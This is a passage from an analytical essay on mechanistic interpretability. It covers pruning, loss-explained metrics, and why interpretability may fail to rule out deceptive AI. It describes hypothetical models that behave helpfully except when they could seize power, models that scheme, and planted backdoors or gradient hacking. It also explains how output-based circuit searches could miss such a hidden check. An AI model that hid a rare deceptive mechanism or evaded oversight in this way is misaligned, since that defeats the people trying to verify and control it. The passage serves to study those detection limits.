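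For pruning, the dispute confuses two properties, being hard to understand and being hard to detect. The finite-state machine is hard to understand but easy to detect, because it affects ordinary outputs and removing it would immediately raise the divergence. The unit with a threshold of 5 is easy to understand from its formula but hard to detect by sampling, only because it rarely activates. The models that lost their Lithuanian are a real example of serious damage that English tests barely detected, although no one had tried to hide it.

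Hubinger's argument is stronger for deception than for rare mechanisms in general. To deceive people effectively, a model would probably have to plan and to predict their reactions. Those abilities are useful on many ordinary inputs, so removing them would show up in an average. But the part that controls when they are used for deception could be much smaller. If pruning removed only that part, the pruned network would still plan and predict as before, and would differ from the original only in the rare situations that activate that part in the original.

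### Does explaining most of the loss help?

Interpretability researchers often report the percentage of loss that an explanation accounts for. They take the loss of a crude baseline, such as a model that ignores context, and ask how much of the improvement from there to the full network remains when the explanation takes the network's place:

share explained = (baseline loss − explanation's loss) / (baseline loss − full network's loss)

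A weak baseline can make a poor substitute look good. In the previous section, keeping only the subcomponents with an importance above zero raised the loss from 2.71 to 2.94 nats. Assigning equal probability to all 50,277 tokens would give a loss of 10.82. With that as the baseline, the share explained is 7.88/8.11, or 97%, even though the model had already reached a loss of 2.94 about 12% of the way through its training. A stronger baseline would give a lower percentage.

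Bushnaq made the same conversion in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* for sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rewrite a model's activations as combinations of a few features. He estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders then available into a single layer usually reduces a language model's performance to that of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation. He extrapolated this from general scaling trends and did not measure it directly.

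In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a December 2023 dialogue between interpretability researchers, one participant used similar reasoning to argue that explanations need to account for about 99% of performance. They estimated that an explanation covering less than 98% of GPT-4's improvement over simple word statistics performs no better than the weaker GPT-3.5. Such an explanation might leave out everything that makes GPT-4 dangerous.

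Another participant found the point compelling but doubted that 99% was necessary. They thought the differences that matter for safety come from a few crucial places where GPT-4 succeeds and GPT-3.5 fails, so researchers could concentrate on those. Some of the lost performance might also come from the ablation, which puts the network into states it never normally enters. The first participant saw no reason to blame the ablation when the explanation could be wrong.

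If the important differences are concentrated in a few cases, an average is a poor way to find them, and a 99% threshold is no safer than a 98% one. This is a reason to test the crucial cases directly. The effect of ablation is easier to settle, because an evaluator can compare several kinds of ablation. A loss that appears with only one kind is more likely to be an artefact.

An explanation can account for all of a system's loss on the test data and still miss how it behaves on other inputs. Suppose a system acts as a helpful assistant except in situations where it could seize power. If those situations never occur in the test data, the explanation "it acts as a helpful assistant" accounts for 100% of the loss. Only an explanation that held on all possible inputs would rule out the exception.

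Defenders of the measure reply that anyone who reached 99.9% with an explanation that people understand, confirmed by a strict test such as causal scrubbing, would have learned nearly everything that training put into the model. A fairly large share of inputs would probably lead a deceptive system to consider whether to deceive, so the explanation would have to include that reasoning. They accept that the remaining 0.1% could matter, and that a planted backdoor or gradient hacking could defeat the approach.

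This reply depends on what the explanation has to account for. Suppose the system checks on every input whether it could seize power, and on every test input the answer is no. The check never changes the output on those inputs, so leaving it out changes neither the loss nor the KL divergence, and a circuit search that penalises every node it keeps would remove it. Someone who judges the pruned network by its outputs would have no reason to look for the check. The reply is stronger for researchers who try to explain all of a network's internal activity, because they would find a component that is active but seems to have no effect.

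### Evidence that something is absent

*Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, a 2025 post, argues that researchers can gather evidence about whether a model contains circuits for deception, but that strictly proving it has none "seems incredibly hard" because they may have missed them. Participants in the 2023 dialogue similarly argued that components nobody has explained could contain scheming, in which a model pretends to share its developers' aims. They added that even a complete translation of the network into a huge program with understandable variables might not rule out scheming, because parts that look harmless individually could produce it together.

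One participant doubted that interpretability would ever justify reducing the odds of scheming by more than a factor of ten, which would lower a starting probability of 10% to about 1.1%. Evidence that a model is scheming could be much easier to obtain, since a single input that makes it try to seize control would be enough. The factor of ten is a personal judgement, but the asymmetry also applies to pruned networks, since one input on which a pruned network behaves differently from the original would refute a claim that they match.

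In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) describes how Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved away from trying to understand models completely and towards work it can check on measurable tasks with current systems. This makes it easier to tell whether a method is useful, but a method that succeeds on such tasks may still miss a rare mechanism that none of them activates.

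Test models with planted faults can measure how often a search succeeds, but that rate may not hold for faults that arise naturally, which limits its value as evidence that a model has none. The dialogue describes this problem for scheming. If the builders of the test models are limited to ordinary fine-tuning, the planted fault may be much easier to find than a natural one. If they are allowed any method, they can design the fault to defeat the tools under test, which may then fail even though they would have caught a natural fault. The success rate on planted faults could therefore be too high or too low, and nobody can tell by how much without a confirmed natural example for comparison.
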